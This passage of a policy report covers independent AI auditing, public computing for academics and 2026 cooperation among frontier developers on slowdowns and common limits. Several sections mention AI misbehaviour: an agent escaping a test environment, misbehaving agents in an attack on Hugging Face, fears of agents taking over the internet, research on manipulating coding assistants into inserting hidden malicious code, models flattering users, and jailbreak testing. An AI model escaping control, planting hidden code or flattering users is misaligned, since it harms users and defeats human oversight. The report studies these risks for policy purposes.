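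AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of AI companies who, Brundage told The Decoder, "know where the bodies are buried". Its goal was $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. The listed donors included the AI Underwriting Company, which offers insurance and standards for AI and would benefit if more companies wanted audits. AVERI accepts free use of models from the leading developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). A developer could withdraw that free use, though this would harm AVERI less than losing its main source of money.

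AVERI helps set standards and does not perform audits itself, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains. There is no public sign that this has changed. Brundage hopes that business customers and insurers will pressure developers even if governments do not. A bank could require an audit before signing a chatbot contract, and an insurer could charge less to cover an audited model. But a developer that sells little or nothing would feel hardly any of this pressure, however dangerous the models it used internally.

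### Evaluators in law

Governments have started to mention outside evaluators in their rules, but few rules require a full audit.

| Measure | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluations of the most powerful models, if signatories can find qualified evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers explain how they use outside evaluators and how far these took part in assessing a new model |
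| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California |
| Illinois' act | Yearly independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress | Independent audits |
| White House accord, voluntary | An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether a company's safety controls work |

A developer could comply with California's SB 53 by truthfully stating that no outside evaluator had taken part. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly audits. According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code goes further than SB 53 and covers models already on the market. But it excuses companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator, and few qualified evaluators exist.

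In an April 2026 *Scaling Laws* interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the weaknesses of the Californian and New York laws, and Brundage argued for auditing organisations as well as their models. Interest in stronger rules has grown since. By October, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, although legislators were still learning what evaluators do.

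President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls to monitor a company's models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of his message to the companies as "police yourselves".

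The accord still asks for more than the 2023 White House commitments, which did not include audits. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord's main gap is that it does not define who may act as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by allowing strangers to investigate thoroughly, or by hiring a firm to check only a few of its controls, even if that firm had helped to design them. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter auditor qualifications, but the example shows why some are necessary.

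### Who pays the auditors

The 2020 report suggested that auditors might protect their reputations, since companies in finance prefer accountants whom investors trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes a more cautious view, citing the scandals at Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts had passed outside audits. An auditor that depends on a few large clients has a strong reason not to upset them. Making the fee independent of the findings helps only partly, because the auditor may still want to be hired again.

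In other industries, auditors often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their yearly fees as a threat to their independence. An audit firm whose only clients were five leading AI developers would get an average of 20% from each, so at least one would exceed both limits. The firm would need other clients or another source of funding.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways to pay for audits by the end of 2026. They also proposed an independent body to oversee auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants after Enron. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed that a central organisation accredit and fund evaluators. It said in September that safety claims still rested entirely on tests by the companies or by firms they had chosen. That claim overlooks tests by government institutes, although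 these too have mostly relied on the companies' consent.

### Access without capture

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that they were slowing down. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Such access would be a large improvement on sending questions to a model for a few weeks. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents would be as useless to them as none. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) likewise raised the question of how to ensure that evaluators' new access produces useful results.

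But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may befriend them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that large banks and American nuclear plants already have inspectors on site. Those inspectors answer to a regulator, but Amodei's evaluators would have no comparable authority behind them. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two might help, though each new team would need time to learn how a company works.

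Anthropic would also keep the right to delete proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Amodei said the company could not delete a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that reserving any such right meant having "already lost the game", and Edwards expected decisions about deletions to be political and commercial. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests a way to limit abuse, because an auditor who has seen the whole text can tell the public if the company deletes too much. An arbitrator could settle disputes.

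Technology may eventually reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed similar methods. For now, auditors who need to see the most sensitive material usually have to work under confidentiality agreements.

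### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated very roughly that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. Four level 1 audits a year for each of five leading developers would cost $6 million to $12 million in total. That is a small sum for companies of their size, but audit costs could be a serious burden for a start-up.

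The delay may matter more to a leading developer. If it released four models a year and waited three weeks for an audit before each, it would lose 12 weeks a year. A company that accepted this delay alone could fall behind its rivals, but a legal duty that covered every developer would remove most of that disadvantage. Auditors could also review once a year what changes slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, and concentrate on the new model before each release.

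Skilled evaluators are harder to find than funding. In January 2026 only a few hundred people worked full-time evaluating the safety of the most capable models, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Chiodo argued that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, and many of the best candidates already work for the developers or own shares in them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests training academics, letting large accounting firms hire specialists for parts of an audit, and licensing auditors in several skill tiers. Former employees of a developer could help with narrow technical questions but not lead its audit. According to the paper, these measures could supply enough people for the lower levels of audit fairly soon, but not for levels 3 and 4 across the industry. A government that required the higher levels immediately might therefore get hurried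 audits by unqualified people, which could be worse than no audits if customers and regulators trusted the results.

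## Computing power for academic researchers

University researchers could do much of the outside checking that audits require, since their salaries do not depend on how well a company's product performs. But in 2020 few had enough computing power to study the biggest AI models. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay for much more academic computing power, so that academics could check companies' claims. The United States has since built a national programme, but it has much less computing power than the companies do, and only some of its projects study AI systems for weaknesses.

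### Four uses for public computers

The April 2020 report listed four things academics could do with more computing power. These included training open models that anyone could inspect, as alternatives to commercial ones, and examining the commercial models more closely. Outsiders need little computing power to send questions to a model over the internet. Running a copy on their own machines might reveal problems that remote testing misses, but some language models were already too large for a single computer.

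The third use was automated testing, in which one AI system searches another for failures and hidden biases. This takes more computing power as the systems become more complex. Finally, academics could repeat a company's training run to check whether it needed as much computing power as the company said.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already gave some academics free computing time. Brundage and colleagues thought governments would be more reliable, because a company may cut such a scheme when its business suffers. They admitted that public money might do more good elsewhere, and that computing power alone would not close the gap between universities and companies.

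### The gap between companies and universities

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) measured this gap using a dataset of 650 notable models, counting a model as large if it ranked in the top quarter of its contemporaries for computing power. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 alone and universities built one. The rest came from collaborations and other kinds of institution.

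The gap in everyday research was smaller. In 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, so many company researchers used much the same machines as university researchers.

Access to computing power also differs among universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that the gap in AI research between large companies and less prestigious universities had widened since 2012, when modern AI methods began to spread, and attributed this to unequal access to computing power.

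More recent figures suggest that the gap is widening. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading company supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates, the companies' lead doubles roughly every two years, so a public programme can expand quickly and still fall further behind.

Money explains only part of the difference. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large training runs need specialist engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and that many academics prefer questions that need less computing power. A grant of computer time would not change either.

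### The American programme

John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who led Stanford's AI institute, were among those who called for a government-backed research cloud before the 2020 report came out. Congress took up the idea that year and ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The task force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (January 2023), called for $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and other resources. The government would invest $750 million in new resources every two years to keep them up to date.

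Congress has provided far less. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, opened a two-year pilot in January 2024 using existing government computers and donations from companies. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the pilot $30 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The task force's plan would have cost an average of $433 million a year, more than 14 times as much. This comparison somewhat understates the pilot's resources, because the $30 million excludes the value of the borrowed machines and donations.

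The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That is $7 million a year, but the task force had expected the operator to need $55 million to $65 million. The award doesn't pay for research or new hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

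Some new computing power may come from a separate $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

Future funding is uncertain. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF promised to take NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but asked for $655 million for all its AI work, about a third less than in 2025. The request would cut NSF's regular budget by nearly 55%, according to Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). Congress may well refuse, since it gave NSF more than twice what the president had requested for 2026, by the University of Colorado's calculation.

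In July 2026 the U.S. government also pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). But some of that money may go to laboratories that use AI for work such as discovering new materials and never test AI companies' claims.

### The pilot's capacity and one training run

In *The NAIRR Pilot*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that the computing systems the pilot offered in April 2024 could together perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, about as many as 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at full speed for a year, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. CSET estimated that they would need 64 days to train GPT-4, which implies about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. In theory, then, they could have trained GPT-4 almost six times in a year, or about twice at a more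 realistic 40% of capacity.

But other sciences used most of the machines' time. The time allocated to AI projects by mid-2024 came to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or 15% of the amount used to train GPT-4. Even combined, these allocations would not have been enough to train one model at the 10^25 operations where the EU's extra duties normally start. CSET left out some hours that the pilot had not assigned to a particular machine, so the true total was somewhat higher.

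One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the NAIRR pilot's capacity and was due to close that October. The other systems together were equivalent to only about 600 H100s. The pilot has since added more machines, and companies have donated computing time. The largest donation with a published size may be the one million hours of H100 time reported in Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). At CSET's conversion rate, this is about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, nearly as much as all the time allocated by mid-2024. Meta planned to buy 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, enough to provide a million hours of H100 time in less than three hours.

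### Britain, the EU and California

| Programme | Size | Main intended users | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR pilot | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100s in April 2024, shared with other sciences | Researchers, teachers and students, with some start-ups | Opened in January 2024 |
| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips in Isambard-AI, in Bristol, and a smaller machine in Cambridge | Researchers and small companies | Isambard-AI fully open from July 2025 |
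| EU AI factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | Start-ups and small companies, with some researchers | First seven sites chosen in December 2024 |
| California's CalCompute | A plan for a public computing cluster | Researchers and start-ups | Plan due by January 2027, if the legislature funds the work |

Each GH200 includes a graphics processor of the same generation as the H100. Isambard-AI alone is therefore about as powerful as all the systems in the American pilot were in April 2024, although Britain has about a fifth of America's population. Isambard-AI was also designed for AI, while Summit was a general scientific machine.

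The EU's AI factories are meant largely to help European companies compete, so they are less closely related to the 2020 proposal. California's SB 53 sets up only a group to plan a computing cluster, CalCompute. The state could in principle use the cluster to help academics test the claims large developers make in their safety frameworks.

### What researchers do with the time

By September 2026 the NAIRR pilot had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. The task force had named AI auditing, testing and safety among the fields that would benefit. One of NAIRR's four current goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust", and the other three are faster discovery, a trained workforce and wider use of public and private resources. Checking companies' claims, the reason for the 2020 recommendation, is not a separate goal.

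NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects. One uses AI to identify farm pests, another uses it to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and the other three study AI itself.

Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while the assistants' work still looked normal, and found that this was a real risk. A group at Northeastern University is building a service that lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Researchers at Cornell University tested AI systems on tying and untying knots in a simulated rope. The systems untied simple knots well but did worse on more complex ones.

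All three could help outsiders judge what companies say about their models, and the Louisiana work is close to the scrutiny that Brundage and colleagues had in mind. But NSF does not describe any of the five as a test of a particular company's claim. It chose them from more than 600 teams to show what the programme had achieved, so they are weak evidence of how common such tests are among the other teams.

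Academics will probably do few direct checks, because they advance their careers more through new results than by repeating someone else's work, and a programme that invites proposals on any subject will mostly receive proposals about other things. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted public computing schemes to favour research that companies neglect, including work on safety and on understanding large models. A funder could go further and reserve a share of its computing time for replication.

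### Access to models

Chips are no longer the main obstacle to testing leading models that users cannot download. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Generating 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a model with 100 billion parameters would therefore take about 2 × 10^19 operations. The computing time the pilot had allocated by mid-2024 would have covered about 160,000 such tests. The pilot was far too small to reproduce GPT-4, but it had plenty of capacity for testing models that researchers could obtain.

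Open-weight models still require a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would need at least 25 of them just to load the model. Public computing resources are very useful for this, and once the model is loaded, the researcher can alter it or study its internal activity without asking its developer.

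Academics have readily studied models that companies released. Google published BERT, a language model, in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT-family models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. The release let academics examine a model that most could not have afforded to train, but it also gave Google some influence over what they studied.

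Fully open models would give researchers more independence by letting them inspect the training data as well. NSF announced that it is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a set of such models, led by the Allen Institute for AI. The total is about five times the pilot's 2026 funding. The project comes closest to the open alternatives proposed in 2020, but its models are mainly for sciences such as biology, and what researchers learn from them may not apply to a company's closed model.

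OpenAI and Meta also had programmes that let selected academics use GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Through NAIRR, researchers can apply for credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), and Amazon's cloud business offered credits for at least 20 projects. Credits help pay for large automated tests, but they normally give researchers only the access of an ordinary customer, as is the case for most outside testers.

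Like auditors, researchers may avoid criticising a company for fear of losing access. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a Google researcher who reportedly lost her job over a critical paper she co-wrote about large language models. University researchers, especially those with permanent posts, have more protection, but a company could still decline to renew their credits.

A public body, like the staged release board proposed in 2021, could distribute the access instead. Besiroglu and colleagues suggested that NAIRR could set a standard procedure for giving researchers deeper access while protecting companies' secrets. The published duties of the new NAIRR operations centre include a national portal, training and user support, but not setting such a procedure.

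## Cooperation between rival developers since 2023

A company can pay bounties, publish system cards or admit auditors regardless of what its rivals do. In 2019 Askell and colleagues hoped for something harder to achieve, that companies would be careful because they could count on each other to be careful too. By early December 2026, the leading developers had exchanged some safety information, OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models, and the heads of several companies had publicly supported slowing AI development, but the developers had not agreed on any limit that would make one of them stop.

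### What rivals may agree on

Antitrust law, which forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete, is one obstacle to cooperation between developers. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

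Brundage and colleagues warned in an appendix to their April 2020 report that collaboration between AI laboratories could raise antitrust issues even when its purpose was beneficial, such as making claims easier to verify. In their article *AI & Antitrust*, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield then assessed whether cooperation proposals complied with European competition law. They found that some could conflict with it and suggested designs that would reduce the risk.

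The antitrust risk depends on what the companies share or promise. If one company tells another how to block a new jailbreak, both products become safer and the two compete as hard as before. American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about computer security threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A joint testing standard is riskier, because large companies could write one that small rivals cannot afford to meet. An agreement not to release a stronger model before June is much riskier than that, because better models are what the companies compete to offer.

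A safety motive may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this ruling might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

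Most experts in that survey opposed a special exemption for AI safety but wanted the authorities to give guidance. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, an analysis by Miller, a lawyer, likewise argued that existing routes leave AI companies more room to work together on safety than the debate over an exemption suggests.

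### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members can discuss dangerous capabilities at the forum without campaign groups present, unlike in the Partnership on AI.

Much of what the Frontier Model Forum publishes is about methods. One technical report describes how to test whether a model could help people carry out a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate. Rivals that use the same method can compare results, and each spends less on developing tests.

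In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information carries less antitrust risk, because a company can warn its rivals about an attack without discussing prices or release dates. The agreement doesn't require a company that receives a warning to delay anything. The sharing is secret, so its effects are unknown.

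### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated more visibly in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. They published the results that August.

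OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

Anthropic judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, and every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. Both companies published some results that favoured their competitor, which makes the exercise more credible.

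A rival is in some ways an ideal tester because it has the skill to find flaws and a commercial reason to look hard. But all six models were already on sale, so the findings could not delay a release. Each company also used tests it had developed largely on its own models, and neither presented the results as an exact ranking. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

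There is no clear public record of a second round, so mutual testing remains a pilot. Repeating the tests on unreleased models would be a much stronger form of cooperation, because each company would learn about the other's next product and could publish reasons not to release it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers promised in Seoul to stop if a risk became intolerable. They did not make this conditional on their rivals' actions, but several of their safety frameworks contain exceptions that are. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

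Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception. Anthropic reasoned that once a rival had released a dangerous system, Anthropic itself would add little to the danger. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made some of its measures depend on whether others adopted them.

That reasoning works better for some dangers than others. A terrorist who can already get help from one model without safeguards gains little from a second. But if two companies each build a system with an independent 10% chance of disastrously escaping human control, the chance that at least one does so is 19%, nearly double the risk from a single system.

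These clauses can also discourage carelessness. In terms of the 2019 payoff model, a company gains less by cutting corners if it knows its rivals will follow. But a single careless developer can release all the others from their promises, even if it never made one itself.

Anthropic also made its best-known promise conditional. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment and, according to *TIME*, would now delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

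The change has a reasonable basis, since a careful company that drops out may leave development to careless ones. But it is often hard to know which company is ahead. If two companies are close and each believes the other is leading, such a condition would not stop either of them.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The promise applies regardless of who is leading, but only if Anthropic changes its own opinion, which no outsider can test.

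### Shorter tests and shelved models

Some evidence suggests that competition has reduced the time for safety work. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Both could be true, because software can run thousands of known tests in an afternoon, but people still need time to find unforeseen dangers.

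In July 2026, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, the Associated Press reported (Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). That September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning about the danger but thought the company was trying its best (Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

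On the other side, OpenAI has twice put safety ahead of speed. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, and it later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

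These decisions are better evidence of restraint than any promise, but they may have had other causes. After the attack on Hugging Face, another public failure could have driven away OpenAI's customers and strengthened legal cases against it. The wait was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its decisions show that a leading developer can withstand a delay of weeks, but because OpenAI acted alone, they do not show that its rivals would hold back in return.

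### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a broader slowdown. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expected AI systems to do more and more of the work of developing their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thought no laboratory understood its models or could monitor them well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer.

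Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back on its own "as needed", but this would not be enough. As summarized by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki also wanted international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety standards. His plan for making AI safe relied heavily on AI systems that could do safety research themselves. OpenAI was already moving in that direction. On the day the essay appeared, it reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

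Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, an idea Anthropic adopted immediately. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said development would continue under this plan, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

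Amodei acted then because AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two would now be worthwhile.

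Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Amodei had written that some conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

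### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, claiming that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses. They object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are false.

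In the complaint, the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and cite his remark about a waiver to show that the companies knew the legal risk. This creates a problem for the 2019 proposals, because Askell and colleagues wanted companies to build trust by publicly stating that they shared the same concerns, and the plaintiffs are using that kind of statement as evidence of a conspiracy.

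The plaintiffs still have to show that the rivals had an agreement. Rivals may lawfully reach the same decision independently, and an executive's praise for an essay is not necessarily a commitment. Neither side appears to have won a ruling on the question by early December. But even a weak lawsuit may lead company lawyers to discourage talks about release dates or limits on the speed of development.

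AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for protection. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had mentioned. A moat is business slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their position. There is no public sign that Congress or the regulators have granted an exemption.

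### Proposals for common limits

The companies' later proposals focused on standards and measurements. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

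On 22 November OpenAI suggested how to set a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring progress by how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further to follow instructions or solve problems. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, its loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text, and its perplexity is e raised to that loss. Both are lower when the model predicts better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

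Pachocki expected important new abilities to appear when the loss reached about 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they would help competitors gauge its progress.

These figures are hard to compare between companies. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, and shorter pieces are easier to predict. Suppose one company's model splits 100 words into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, for a total of 91. Another company's model splits the same words into 180 tokens with an average loss of 0.60, for a total of 108.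 The second model looks better per token but is worse at predicting the text. The companies could avoid this by measuring loss per word or per character on the same text.

A company could also cheat by making its model worse at predicting something unimportant, which would keep it within the limit without making it much less powerful. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) noted that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. They thought a limit would be good but less effective than other ways of slowing development. Pachocki himself had acknowledged that the measure does not capture progress made after pre-training.

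On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on how far AI could surpass people, and to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

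Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and said that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which he said a complete system would have to address.

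American and European laws use computing power as their measure, which also has drawbacks. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, needed fewer than 10^26 training operations, the threshold in California's law. Better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power, and loss reflects at least some of that progress.

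The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan resembles a strategy proposed in 2019, in which each company discloses a little more as others do. Anthropic responded within two weeks with figures that companies rarely publish. But both disclosures concern capability rather than safety, so they would help more as part of an agreement that let companies slow down in response.

### What outsiders could check

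| Proposal | Support by early December 2026 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's slowdown, 6 September | OpenAI promised to hold back its own models when necessary | Pauses that OpenAI announces, but not whether it should have paused sooner |
| Amodei's three steps, 12 September | Anthropic adopted the first; the heads of three rivals voiced support | Reports by Anthropic's outside evaluators, after any deletions |
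| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside tests, if companies disclose them |
| Common limits, 22 and 30 November | OpenAI proposed them; Anthropic offered to work on shared measures | The two companies' own loss figures |

The companies have not yet set a common limit. If they do, someone will have to measure unreleased models inside each company, since a developer could cross the limit months before releasing the model.

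Anthropic has also published figures that help others follow its progress. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic planned to let outside evaluators monitor these figures.

An early test of such access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers advance faster.

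Anthropic has a sensible reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but doing so also prevents them from checking that it is complying with an agreement. METR was still free to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. If the companies all trusted the same evaluator, it could confirm that they were all within a limit without telling any of them how the others had built their models.

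### Who would gain from a slowdown

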